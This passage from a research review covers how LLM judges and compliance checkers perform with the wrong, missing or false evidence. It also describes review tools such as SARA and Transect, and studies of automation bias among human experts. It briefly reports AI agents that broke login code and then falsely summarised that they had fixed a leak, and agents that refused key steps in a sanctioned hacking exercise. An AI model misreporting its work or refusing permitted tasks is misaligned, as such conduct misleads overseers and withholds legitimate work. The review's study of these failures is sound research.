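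These judges received no material except the passages, and they could answer "not enough information". Yoo's auditor, by contrast, could write a good report from the policy passage and add the citations afterwards. The 43 verdicts are not all errors, since a judge may have learned the answer in training or found something relevant in a passage written for another claim. An answer from training is still a problem in a compliance checker, because the reviewer has no evidence to check.

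### What an LLM judge has to see

The opposite experiment takes the relevant evidence away from the judge and measures how much it then misses. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked an assistant what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain the answer. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When also given the passages, it identified one that gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

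Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho tested three automated judges on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.5 for guessing. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but it scored far lower without the document than the cheapest did with it. A company that wants better findings should probably make sure its checker receives the right pages before paying for a stronger model.

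On answers to questions, a judge with no source found 61% of the errors that human annotators had marked. With the source for a different answer, it found 76%, although that source held no information about the errors. It found more because it flagged more overall, and some of the extra flags happened to land on real errors. False alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. With the correct source, the judge found 92% of the errors and raised 7.5 false alarms. Tests that give a checker mismatched evidence should therefore include texts without errors, because on faulty texts alone the wrong source can look like an improvement.

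The shares of errors found are less certain than the results for the 1,100 claims, because a language model decided whether each complaint referred to a marked error. Under a stricter rule based on quoted text, seeing the source no longer gave an advantage on this dataset, partly because a judge that quotes almost everything scores well under that rule.

The judge kept 98% of its sensitivity when it saw only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, though it raised slightly more false alarms. When Kumar and colleagues removed those sentences and left the rest, false alarms nearly tripled, much as the missing annex caused a false alarm in the first section's example. Compliance work may require more than 11% of the text, because a search can match the wording of a specific claim, but the page that satisfies a legal requirement may share few words with the requirement.

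Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, but also lowered sensitivity by half a percentage point. Citations are therefore worth requiring, even though their number is a poor measure of quality.

Giving an automated judge a reference answer can make it less accurate. A judge that checked news summaries against the original article wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences. This rose to 70% when the judge was also given a good human-written summary, apparently because it flagged facts that the human writer had left out. The reference did help on questions with a single correct answer. Article 12 allows many adequate ways to keep logs, so a checker that compares every file with one exemplary file may raise similar false alarms.

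Kumar and colleagues also had a model revise its own text in response to a judge's complaints. When the judge had not seen the instructions that the text was supposed to follow, the share of instructions satisfied fell from 84% to 70%. Asking the model to revise without giving it any complaints raised the share to 87%. This is a reason for caution about tools that automatically rewrite documentation until a checker stops objecting. The benefit of showing the source is much better supported than the researchers' explanation of it, because only 32 of the 81 predictions they wrote down in advance and tested met the bar they had set.

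### The final answer and the full record

Automated checkers of what an AI system did often lack the record of its actions. In *REALCLAWBENCH*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) built 281 tasks from employees' real requests to AI agents that edit files and run commands. They asked an LLM auditor to classify each result as done, partly done, failed, unclear or missing, and compared its answers with human labels. One version of the auditor saw the task, the grading criteria and the agent's final output. The other also saw summaries of the agent's actions, data about the run, reconstructed evidence from the task and the results of a program that tested the final files.

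| | Output only | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human labels | 31.7% | 81.5% |
| Kappa | 0.128 | 0.748 |
| Unfinished work marked as done | 21.0% | 4.2% |
| Finished work not marked as done | 64.9% | 12.3% |
| Rule violations missed | 29.7% | 11.4% |

When the auditor saw only the output, it agreed with people little better than chance. It accepted a lot of unfinished work, but more often it failed to credit finished work, presumably because the final message rarely proves that the agent did the job.

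One task was to stop a program from putting a raw error message, which might contain users' access tokens, into its error reports. Of 44 attempts, 26 failed. In some of the worst failures, the agent deleted functions that the login process needed, then wrote a summary saying it had fixed the leak. An auditor who could not see the file would have found no sign of the problem in that summary.

The comparison probably overstates what an auditor gains from reading a record. The record included the test program's results, which nearly reveal the answer, and Lv and colleagues did not test the auditor without them. The practical lesson still holds, because a company can write such tests too. A provider's statement that its system keeps logs is like the agent's final message. A short program that uses the system and then looks for the log entry would give the checker much better evidence.

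### Notes that say everything is fine

More evidence can also make a checker worse if some of it is false. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied language models that look for security flaws in computer code with the help of static analysis, which examines code without running it. They took functions with a known flaw and their repaired versions, and added notes like those an analysis tool produces. Some notes were deliberately false. A false assurance stated that a flawed function contained the safety check it was missing, and a false alarm stated that a repaired function lacked the check. Reading the code was enough to refute either. One assurance cited a check on line 12, where the code had only a return statement.

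DeepSeek's deepseek-chat detected 75% of flaws when given true notes about the operations involved, but 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. The largest drop for any model was 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations. With deepseek-chat, they raised the share of repaired functions correctly cleared from 67% to 79%, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

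The written answers suggest why. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances, which it tended to repeat as facts before moving on. But when Liu and Gao asked it in a separate step to compare each note with the code, it refuted 76% of the claims in the false assurances and 79% of those in the false alarms, so it was capable of checking both. The model seems to search the code in response to an alarm but take an assurance as a reason to stop. This pattern is common, though one of Alibaba's models disputed false assurances more often than false alarms.

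This is worse for a reviewer than the reverse would be, because a false assurance leads to a pass, which may go unread. Compliance files contain many assurances, such as a supplier's certificate or last year's clean audit.

Liu and Gao had mixed success with remedies. Printing the contradicting line of code beside a false note did not help. Telling the model to treat assurances as claims that needed checking raised detection by 18 points on the first set of functions, but by only 7 on new ones, a gain that could easily be chance. The most reliable remedy was to check the notes in a separate step and then show the model which claims the code had contradicted. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model's detection rose by 6 points, which was not statistically significant.

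Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, found that an incomplete record can have the same effect as a false assurance, even with some much stronger models. Their judges had to identify when an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. Each judge was given short descriptions of both standards and, in some conditions, a line from a record of replacements. Shah and colleagues deleted half of the 48 replacements from this record, so it listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each judge identified.

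| Judge | Descriptions only | With incomplete record | With record and a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Most of the misses came with no comment, so a reviewer would have seen an ordinary pass. The record helped when it was complete. The judges then caught 47 or 48 of the 48 replacements. In eight of 48 cases without the record, GPT-5.5 had wrongly flagged a standard that a newer document had only updated. These false alarms stopped with the complete record but came back with the warning. The judges seem to have either followed the record or ignored it, rather than weighing it against the descriptions.

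A compliance checker needs a similar record to know which version of a law applies. If its record lacked the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, it might report that the high-risk duties already apply to a company. A sensible design would use ordinary code to look up replacements in the record and separately have the judge compare the texts without it. A reviewer could then examine the cases where the two results differ.

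### Displayed reasoning and the threshold for objecting

Many AI systems now deliver an answer with an account of the steps they took. In *BEYOND ACCURACY*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that a long account of careful checking made LLM overseers more critical. Five overseers judged restaurant recommendations against a user's stated criteria, such as a limited budget and good service. Each of the 19 tasks had a correct recommendation and one that broke a single criterion, and the customer reviews shown always included the review that exposed the error.

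Chen and colleagues varied the account that came with the recommendation. Overseers saw no account, a four-step summary, a step-by-step check of every criterion, or the same check with an added claim to have re-examined one criterion. For the wrong recommendations, that claim was false. Across 4,551 judgements, the overseers caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail. But when the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, the overseers rejected 39% of correct recommendations with no account and 60% with the most detailed one.

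Signal detection theory separates two reasons why an overseer might reject more answers. Let H be the share of errors it rejects, F the share of correct answers it rejects, and z the function that converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. Discrimination, d′ = z(H) − z(F), measures how well the overseer tells errors from correct answers. The threshold is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], and a more negative value means that the overseer rejects more readily. Between no account and the most detailed one, d′ changed little (2.42 to 2.68), while c fell from −0.94 to −1.58, so the overseers rejected more readily but were not much better at telling errors from correct answers.

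At the 10% prevalence used in the first section, the detailed account would prevent only one or two misses per 1,000 items while adding about 189 false alarms. The effect also differs greatly between models. The share of correct recommendations rejected by Alibaba's Qwen3-Next rose from 58% to 96%, while the share rejected by two Claude Opus models rose by 8 and 11 points. Qwen3-Next was also about as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100) as when it correctly accepted one (94.9), so a confidence cut-off would not have caught the wrong rejections.

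Naming the restaurant in each review reduced wrongful rejections by up to 32 points. Without the names, the overseers' most common stated reason for rejecting correct work was that they could not tell which restaurant a review described. They gave this reason in about 60% of cases, and it disappeared when the names were added. Even with the names, three of the five models rejected more correct work as the account grew longer. Labeling each passage in a compliance file with the system and version it describes would serve the same purpose as the restaurant names.

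These results seem to conflict with those of Liu and Gao, whose models often accepted assurances without checking them, perhaps because the experiments presented the claims differently. Chen and colleagues told the overseers that the assistant was sometimes wrong and put the decisive review on the screen. Liu and Gao described the notes as exact for the code in question, and the model had to discover that a check was missing. Shah and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When the same record appeared as an unverified note, Gemini caught 18 of the 24 outdated citations, up from one. Chen and colleagues did not test hidden errors, so a persuasive account might still conceal a hard-to-find breach.

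### Testing a compliance checker with the wrong evidence

A company can run a small version of these experiments on its own checker. The simplest way is to swap passages between requirements, for example by giving the check on Article 12 logs the passages retrieved for human oversight. The checker should then find no relevant evidence. Another company's description of its logs would be a worse substitute, because those logs might be adequate and the checker would be right to pass the text.

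Suppose the checker passes 80 of 100 requirements when given the right passages, and still passes 30 of those 80 when the passages are swapped. For those 30, the verdict apparently does not depend on the evidence. The checker may be relying on what similar AI systems usually do, or some of the swapped passages may happen to be relevant. Either way, reviewers can start with those 30 verdicts.

The checker also needs a way to report missing or contradictory evidence, so that reviewers do not mistake a failed search for a breach. A model may not use this option, though. When Shah and colleagues let their judges report a conflict between the record and the texts, Gemini did so in 14 of the 24 cases, and each of the other three judges did so in at most three.

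Reviewers, for their part, need the cited passage next to the finding, which some working tools already provide through links to the source.

Several of these experiments used small models. Yoo's auditor and Pavlíček and colleagues' judges are far weaker than the best current systems, which may handle irrelevant evidence better. But larger models can also fail. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 both missed replaced standards that they had caught without the record. None of the studies used a company's own compliance files, and none measured how human reviewers respond to a well-written finding with irrelevant citations. The people who scored Yoo's reports had a reference answer and a score sheet with a column for misused evidence, which reviewers at work usually don't have.

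## Review interfaces built with and for working experts

Reviewers usually have a long document, a checklist and a deadline. Much of their job is finding the right page and keeping track of what is already settled. Several recent tools try to help with this as well as suggest verdicts. The most detailed account of such a tool in daily use comes from sustainability auditing, and nobody seems to have published a comparable one for AI Act documentation.

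### SARA, a checker inside Microsoft Word

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive makes companies report on subjects such as emissions and working conditions. Its standards contain roughly 1,700 requirements, and each company must meet those that are material to its business. *SARA* (Hillebrand, de Oliveira et al., 2026) describes the checker that PwC Germany's auditors use for these reports. Developers at PwC and the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS built SARA as a Word add-in because clients send their drafts as Word files, auditors comment in them, and clients send back revised versions. The auditors previously tracked this process in spreadsheets.

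A panel beside the draft shows the checklist of requirements, arranged by topic (such as climate change) and sub-topic (such as the plan for reducing emissions). A language model has already assigned every paragraph, table and list item in the draft to one or more sub-topics. For each requirement, the model reads only the passages from the same sub-topic and those whose topic is uncertain. If there are none, it reads the whole draft. It then selects the passages that address the requirement and gives a provisional verdict of fulfilled, partially fulfilled or not fulfilled.

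When the auditor clicks on a proposed passage, Word scrolls to it and highlights it, so the auditor can read it in context and confirm or reject it. If the model missed a passage, the auditor can select it in the report and add it with one click. After every change, SARA recomputes the verdict from the confirmed passages. It also splits the verdict into aspects, much as CALLM gives its reasons rule by rule. For example, if a requirement covers an emissions target, its base year and its deadline, the panel would show a separate result for each, with a quotation from the report, so the auditor could see if only the base year were missing.

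The auditor therefore controls the evidence, but the model still produces the verdict. In the first section's example, a reviewer could add the annex on drift detection, and the model would probably then produce the correct verdict. The misreading of the 90-day rule is harder to fix this way, because the model already had the right passage and might misread it again. Hillebrand and colleagues explain in detail how auditors correct the evidence, but say little about how they overrule a verdict when the evidence is right.

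Clients typically revise a report three to six times during an audit. SARA carries the matches, comments and verdicts over to the next draft, compares the two versions, and marks a match as pending if its passage has changed or disappeared. The auditor re-examines only the pending matches. This should save a lot of work, but a passage's meaning can change while its wording stays the same. If the client redefines "own workforce" on page 4 to exclude agency staff, the injury figures on page 60 cover fewer people, even though page 60 is unchanged. Auditors would be wise to also read changed definitions and newly added text.

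Hillebrand and colleagues tested how well SARA finds relevant passages. Experts had marked these passages for 874 requirements in two reports, and the developers compared three ways of choosing what the model reads. In the table, precision and recall (another name for sensitivity) refer to relevant passages instead of breaches and are averaged over requirements. Cost and time are totals for the two reports.

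| What the model reads | Precision | Recall | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages chosen by a search engine | 42.2% | 68.0% | $52.90 | 10.3 min |
| The full report | 44.2% | 70.2% | $126.20 | 12.9 min |
| Passages on the same sub-topic (SARA) | 48.6% | 70.6% | $19.60 | 7.5 min |

The cost saving is large, but the differences in accuracy are small, and two reports are too few to show that these differences would hold elsewhere. For a typical requirement, about half of the passages SARA proposes are irrelevant, and it misses about three in ten relevant passages. Hillebrand and colleagues care more about recall, because an auditor can dismiss an irrelevant passage quickly, while a missing one is a bigger problem. That priority is sensible, but the panel doesn't show what is missing, so an auditor who works only from the proposed passages will sometimes confirm a wrong verdict.

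The accuracy of the "fulfilled" or "not fulfilled" verdicts is unknown even when SARA has found every relevant passage, because the experts marked passages but did not judge compliance. Hillebrand and colleagues plan to use the auditors' stored decisions to improve the matching, and to test the verdicts once they have expert labels. The stored decisions would be a poor substitute for independent labels in that test, because the auditors made them after seeing the model's answer. The developers also did not measure whether auditors work faster or make fewer mistakes with SARA.

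### The earlier tools that only ranked passages

SARA developed from the Automated List Inspection tool (ALI) of 2019, which ranked the passages of a financial report by their relevance to each accounting requirement and left the judgement to the auditor. ALI's best early version combined weighted word counts with a simple statistical classifier (*sustain.AI*, 2023). Hillebrand, Pielka and colleagues, who wrote that paper, built a tool of the same name that did the same job for sustainability reports with a small language model. The user chose a requirement, and the tool highlighted the most relevant passages.

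Auditors labelled 92 German company reports for this project. An average report contained 972 pieces of text, of which only two or three were relevant to a given requirement. The tool's top three suggestions included 48% of the relevant pieces that could fit in three suggestions. The figure was 90% on a second collection, in which companies answered standard questions in fixed sections. That collection was also much larger and had fewer requirements, so the layout may explain only part of the difference. Even so, a provider that arranges its technical documentation by article of the AI Act will probably make it easier for both software and people to check.

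*Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models* (2025) later added verdicts by combining a successor of ALI with a language model that judged whether the retrieved passages met the requirement.

### Screening 56,198 web pages in stages

An auditor using SARA eventually goes through the whole checklist, but Germany's statutory health insurers publish more on their websites than specialists can keep re-reading. Möller (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites*, sorted 56,198 pages from 84 sites in stages. Fixed rules and a cheap language model first selected 18,215 pages. Language models then reviewed these pages more thoroughly and produced 35,998 records, each about a passage that might be outdated, medically doubtful or legally incomplete.

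A program then searched the saved page for the words each record quoted and found them in 87% of the records. The other records, more than 4,600, remain in the workload until somebody checks the quotation. As with Yoo's citation check, a match proves only that the words are on the page. Möller also uses selected recent changes in law and medicine to trigger a check against the official source, because a page and the model reviewing it may both reflect the same outdated law.

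Möller requires any public claim about a page or an insurer to have a located quotation with its context, a check against an official source where one applies, a review of the counterarguments, and a documented human decision. This is a good rule for accusations, but the study reports no such human decisions, so the share of records that describe real problems is unknown. The workflow also sent 21,452 records for case review, which would take one person nearly 450 working days at ten minutes each.

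The pages that the workflow set aside may also have problems. Möller had another model read 300 of them, mostly from the riskier categories, and it flagged 100 as possibly needing review. These figures can't be used to estimate the rate of missed problems, because the pages were deliberately selected and no human checked the model's results. They are still a good reason for an interface to label such pages "not reviewed in depth" instead of showing them as passes.

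Möller, a consultant, designed the workflow and is the study's only author. The prompts and the routing thresholds are private.

### Three rounds and a unanimous vote

In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) completed the human stages on a smaller body of text. They audited the system prompts (the hidden instructions a developer gives a chatbot or similar tool) of 88 commercial AI products. They looked for instructions that protect users or work against them in eight areas, such as privacy and honesty about being an AI.

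In the first round, a language model prompted to include doubtful cases marked every instruction that might be relevant. Six trained annotators then reviewed its proposals in an interface that showed the full prompt beside a card for each proposal, with the quoted instruction, the suggested label and the model's reason. They could accept, reject or modify the proposal, add a note explaining why, or select an instruction the model had missed. In the third round, three experts settled the labels together, and an instruction counted as problematic only if all three agreed. Of the 2,420 final labels, 74 were "problematic".

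Lin and colleagues required unanimous agreement because a wrong accusation could damage a product's reputation, but this rule also misses more real problems. If three experts each independently recognised 90% of the problematic instructions, all three would recognise only 73%. The experts in this study talked to each other, so they probably missed fewer. A company checking its own files has less to fear from a false accusation and more from a missed breach, so it might keep a finding open as long as one reviewer has doubts about dismissing it.

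The experts also set aside 44 labels as a grey area. For example, one instruction let users override the product's default behaviour at any time, which could be useful customisation or a way around the safety rules. The language model could not set labels aside, because its own instructions forced it to choose between the two labels. Reviewers of compliance findings also need a way to leave a question open, or they will give verdicts that don't show their doubts.

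The annotators agreed closely (0.933) on 20 practice items, and then each worked alone on a share of the prompts. Lin and colleagues did not compare the three rounds with a simpler procedure, so a company cannot learn from their study how much each round improves the result.

### Reviewers who change their criteria

In all these workflows, someone has to decide what the checker should look for, and they may need to revise that decision once they see the material. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in a study of EvalGen, a tool that helps software developers build automated checks for a language model's output. EvalGen suggests criteria, which the user edits, and then writes several possible checks for each criterion, either as code or as instructions for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the user grades some outputs as good or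 bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those grades.

Nine practitioners tried EvalGen on a task that extracted well-known names from tweets. Two at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they accepted those in which most entries were proper nouns. One participant twice gave an output a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades. Five of the nine added criteria or reinterpreted existing ones during the session. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". EvalGen handled it badly, because users had to finish the whole process and start again before they could add a criterion.

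Some of this drift is learning, since people notice problems they had not thought of. Some of it may come from lowering standards to fit whatever the system produces. Both can happen in compliance work. A reviewer's idea of "appropriate" traceability under Article 12 may shift over 50 files, and after twenty thin logs another can look normal. A reviewer who changes the standard should record the change and recheck the earlier findings.

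Shankar and colleagues also measured what people add by choosing the criteria, comparing EvalGen with a fully automatic predecessor on two tasks. For product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs, while the predecessor's nine caught 49%, and both tools wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. For summaries of medical conversations, both caught 33% of the bad ones. The researchers chose the criteria and graded the outputs themselves, and the two tools selected their checks differently, so the gain on the first task may not be entirely due to people choosing the criteria.

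### Reading the records of AI agents

The longest documents reviewers now face are transcripts of AI agents, which can run to thousands of pages. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for reading them, developed mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The paper's example is an agent that used about 13 million tokens (pieces of words) and 79 sub-agents to write a machine-learning paper.

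Transect puts the agent's whole run on a timeline that shows what the agent was doing at each step, when a human intervened and when a sub-agent started. Every label links to the part of the transcript it describes. An LLM judge labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times. All five labels agreed for 82% of the outputs, and a grey strip under the timeline turns darker where they differed. The tool warns the reviewer if average agreement between the judge's repeated labels falls below 80%. It also warns them if agreement rises above 95%, because a judge that makes the same mistake every time will also show high agreement.

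Only two of the 580 outputs were labelled as forming a hypothesis. Pilditch and colleagues suggest that the agent may have formed few hypotheses of its own, or that the judge may have missed some because it could give each output only one label. A reviewer can follow the links and check, which is probably the main advantage of such a tool over a written summary. Pilditch and colleagues did not measure whether the tool saves reviewers time or helps them find more.

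*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends that reviewers read some transcripts before they automate anything. In its example, agents did unexpectedly badly in a hacking exercise, and the transcripts showed that some had refused to carry out key steps. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found only a few of these refusals, because models refuse in many ways. Dubois and colleagues suggest supplementing a random sample with deliberately chosen transcripts, such as those with borderline scores, suspiciously quick successes, or rare but important cases. A compliance reviewer could choose which passing findings to check in the same way, for example by including those based on a single short passage. Reading transcripts can also uncover faults in the test. Researchers using Docent, another transcript tool, found tasks in existing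 tests that no agent could have solved (*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, 2026).

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, tested their interface by asking 71 auditors to provoke failures in AI shopping assistants, with and without AI help. The average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2% when an AI suggested what to try. The auditors often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with little change, which may mean that the drafts were good or that the auditors did not check them closely.

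The table lists the main features of these tools by the task they serve. "Argued" means the developers give reasons for a feature but no measurement of its benefit.

| Feature | Reviewer's task | Evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Passages filtered by topic (SARA) | Find the relevant text | Measured for the software only |
| Jump to the highlighted source (SARA) | Read the evidence in context | Argued |
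| Confirm, reject or add a passage (SARA) | Correct the evidence | Argued |
| Recomputed verdict, split by aspect (SARA) | See which part of a requirement is unmet | Argued |
| Changed passages marked (SARA) | Re-check a new draft | Argued |
| Search for the quoted words (Möller) | Spot unsupported records | Matches counted, benefit argued |
| Three rounds and a unanimous vote (AISPA) | Avoid false accusations | Argued |
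| Editable criteria (EvalGen) | Decide what counts as an error | Measured on two tasks, better on one |
| Timeline linked to the transcript (Transect) | Find episodes worth reading | Argued |
| Suggested tests (Park and colleagues) | Provoke failures | Measured with 71 auditors |

Developers should test explanations such as SARA's split verdicts before relying on them. In *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, Simkute (2024) reviewed earlier research and concluded that explanations of AI output had rarely helped experts in practice. Experts often found them too technical or irrelevant to the task, and some led to over-reliance. Simkute recommends designing explanations with the experts and fitting them to the risk and time pressure of the job.

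### What an audit trail has to hold

Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who would have to act on such audits. The practitioners wanted to know what the audit had covered, how to repeat a successful attack after a fix, and how well the auditing agents themselves worked. Four people are too few to represent a profession, but they could answer none of these questions from a summary of findings, so they would need the underlying records.

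International Standard on Auditing 230 provides a useful test for such records. It requires documentation from which an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit could understand the work done, the evidence and the significant judgements. The documentation must also record who did the work and when. The standard governs audits of financial statements, but its test also works well for automated compliance findings, whose records need a few additional details about the software.

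The record should include the exact wording of the requirement that the checker used and the version of the law it comes from. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) quotes people with experience of audits under a New York City law on hiring software, who say that criteria should let an auditor form an unambiguous opinion on whether a system meets them. A requirement for "appropriate" traceability is too vague for that, so the team has to write down how it interprets the word. If that interpretation changes partway through the review, the record should show which findings came before the change.

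The record needs to include the document version and the exact location of the evidence, preferably with a saved copy, since page numbers change between drafts. It should also list everything the checker received, because a second reviewer could not tell from the quotation alone that the checker never saw the annex.

The checker's details include its version, underlying model, prompt and settings. Pilditch and colleagues recommend keeping a similar set for Transect, together with the source transcripts and label definitions. Outsiders can recompute the totals from Möller's published tables, but they can't repeat a review without the private prompts and saved pages. Vendors may refuse to disclose a prompt, but a company that buys a checker should at least insist on a version number and keep a copy of the checker's inputs and outputs.

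That copy matters because a second run may produce a different answer. Pilditch and colleagues distinguish between reopening stored results, which anyone can do without calling a model, and running the judge again. A new run can also be misleading, because the software may return saved responses from the previous run and make the judge look perfectly consistent. A later run is therefore additional evidence and should not overwrite the original.

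The record should also keep the checker's original verdict when a reviewer changes it. Without the original, nobody can count how often reviewers overrule the checker, or on which requirements. Logging confirmations is as useful as logging overrides, because otherwise a finding that a reviewer checked carefully looks the same as one that nobody opened. The record should also note whether the reviewer saw the checker's verdict before forming an opinion, so that the company can later test its checker against independent judgements.

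Finally, the trail needs to list everything the check covered, including passes that no one has read and requirements that somebody ruled out as not applicable, such as the third paragraph of Article 12 for a tool that ranks job applicants.

### One record for the Article 12 example

In the first section, the checker found that the ranking tool's log failed the lifetime requirement in Article 12, and the reviewer disagreed. A record of that review might look like this example, in which the names, versions and page numbers are invented.

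| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | AI Act, Article 12(1), as amended in July 2026. Team's wording, version 2: "The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime." |
| System and document | Ranking tool, release 4.2. Technical documentation, version 3, saved copy attached |
| Material given to the checker | Sections 6.1 to 6.4, without annexes |
| Checker | Version 1.8, with the model version, prompt and settings in the attached run file |
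| Checker's verdict | Not fulfilled, 1 December 2026, 09:12 |
| Checker's evidence and reason | Section 6.3, page 41: the system deletes log entries after 90 days, so the log does not cover its lifetime |
| Reviewer's verdict | Fulfilled |
| Reviewer's evidence and reason | Section 6.2, page 40: the system logs every ranking with its time and model version. Article 12 concerns the ability to record. Article 19 covers how long the company keeps the records |
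| Reviewer and time | A. Novak, 3 December 2026, 14:20, after seeing the checker's verdict |
| Open doubts | Nobody has tested whether logging is switched on in the live system. Engineering to run a test ranking and look for the entry |
| Linked finding | Article 19: 90 days is shorter than the six-month minimum. Open |

The record cites two passages because the checker and the reviewer relied on different sentences. A second reviewer who had only page 41 could work out why the checker was wrong, but would still have to search the documentation for evidence that the tool meets the requirement.

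## Experiments on people reviewing automated findings

In the sample record above, the reviewer saw the checker's wrong verdict and still corrected it. Automation bias sometimes prevents reviewers from doing this. Liu and Gao summarise research that divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the automated aid did not flag. A reviewer who confirms a false alarm makes an error of commission, while one who overlooks a breach because the checker passed the requirement makes an error of omission.

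Few controlled experiments have tested auditors, lawyers or compliance staff in this role, and none seems to have used AI Act documentation. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments with auditors, so more may follow. For now, most of the evidence comes from medicine. A doctor given a patient's case and a suggested diagnosis is in a similar position to a reviewer given a file and a suggested verdict, so the effects probably run in the same direction. Their size may differ, because a diagnosis is usually less open to interpretation than a phrase like "appropriate" traceability.

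### Law students checking court files

The experiment closest to compliance review concerns debt collection. When a debtor does not respond to a lawsuit, a US court can rule for the creditor by default, but in California the creditor's papers must first meet a list of legal requirements. For example, the complaint must state the date of the last payment, and a sworn declaration must support that date. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that judges whether each requirement is met and quotes the passages it relied on. Software confirms that each quotation is in the file.

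Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave them the assistant's findings for a randomly chosen half of the groups' websites. With or without the findings, students had the same checklist and up to ten minutes per case. With the assistant, average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points to about 94%, and the time per requirement fell by 26%. Each condition included 204 case reviews, with seven requirements per case. The published rates allow a rough estimate of which errors the students avoided with the assistant.

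| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defects missed, out of 89 | 22 | 14 |
| Satisfied requirements wrongly rejected, out of 1,339 | about 145 | about 75 |

Most of the improvement was therefore a drop in false alarms. Six of the eight extra defects the students found with the assistant concerned a single requirement, that the creditor must not ask for more than the original complaint did. Across all other requirements, the students found 56 of 71 defects without the assistant and 58 with it. For a company that mainly worries about missed breaches, a 5-point gain in accuracy is no reason to expect a similar gain in safety.

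The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but for each requirement they accepted a few wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students had judged correctly. The unaided students were a demanding comparison because they rejected files readily and had more time than court staff, who average four minutes per case. The Los Angeles court had granted all 92 requests in one of the study's samples, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. An assistant might help such a court find more defects than it helped the students find.

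### Experts given wrong advice on purpose

Good automated checkers make few errors, so some researchers plant errors in the advice to study how people handle them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this kind from the summer of 2025. In the trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan, each with 20 hours of training in using AI, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

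Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This difference is averaged over all six cases, so if the errors did not affect scores on the three cases with good advice, they lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

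The trial had no group without AI, so it compares good advice with bad but can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. An earlier simulation with 223 healthcare professionals suggests that it is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of the field, reports that wrong recommendations lowered the professionals' accuracy to well below its level without AI.

Experience partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms rated correctly from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced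 readers. In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms from an AI reduced the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 19 of 30 to 7 of 30. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both with and without the AI.

People may defer to any earlier verdict, whether it comes from software or a colleague. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026). Each teacher saw a student's exercise with every answer already marked as correct or incorrect, and a proposed score of 5 out of 10. That score was three points too low in the harsh version, where the fair score was 8, and three points too high in the lenient version, where it was 2. Half of the teachers, chosen at random, were told that a colleague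 had proposed the score, and the rest were told that an algorithm had.

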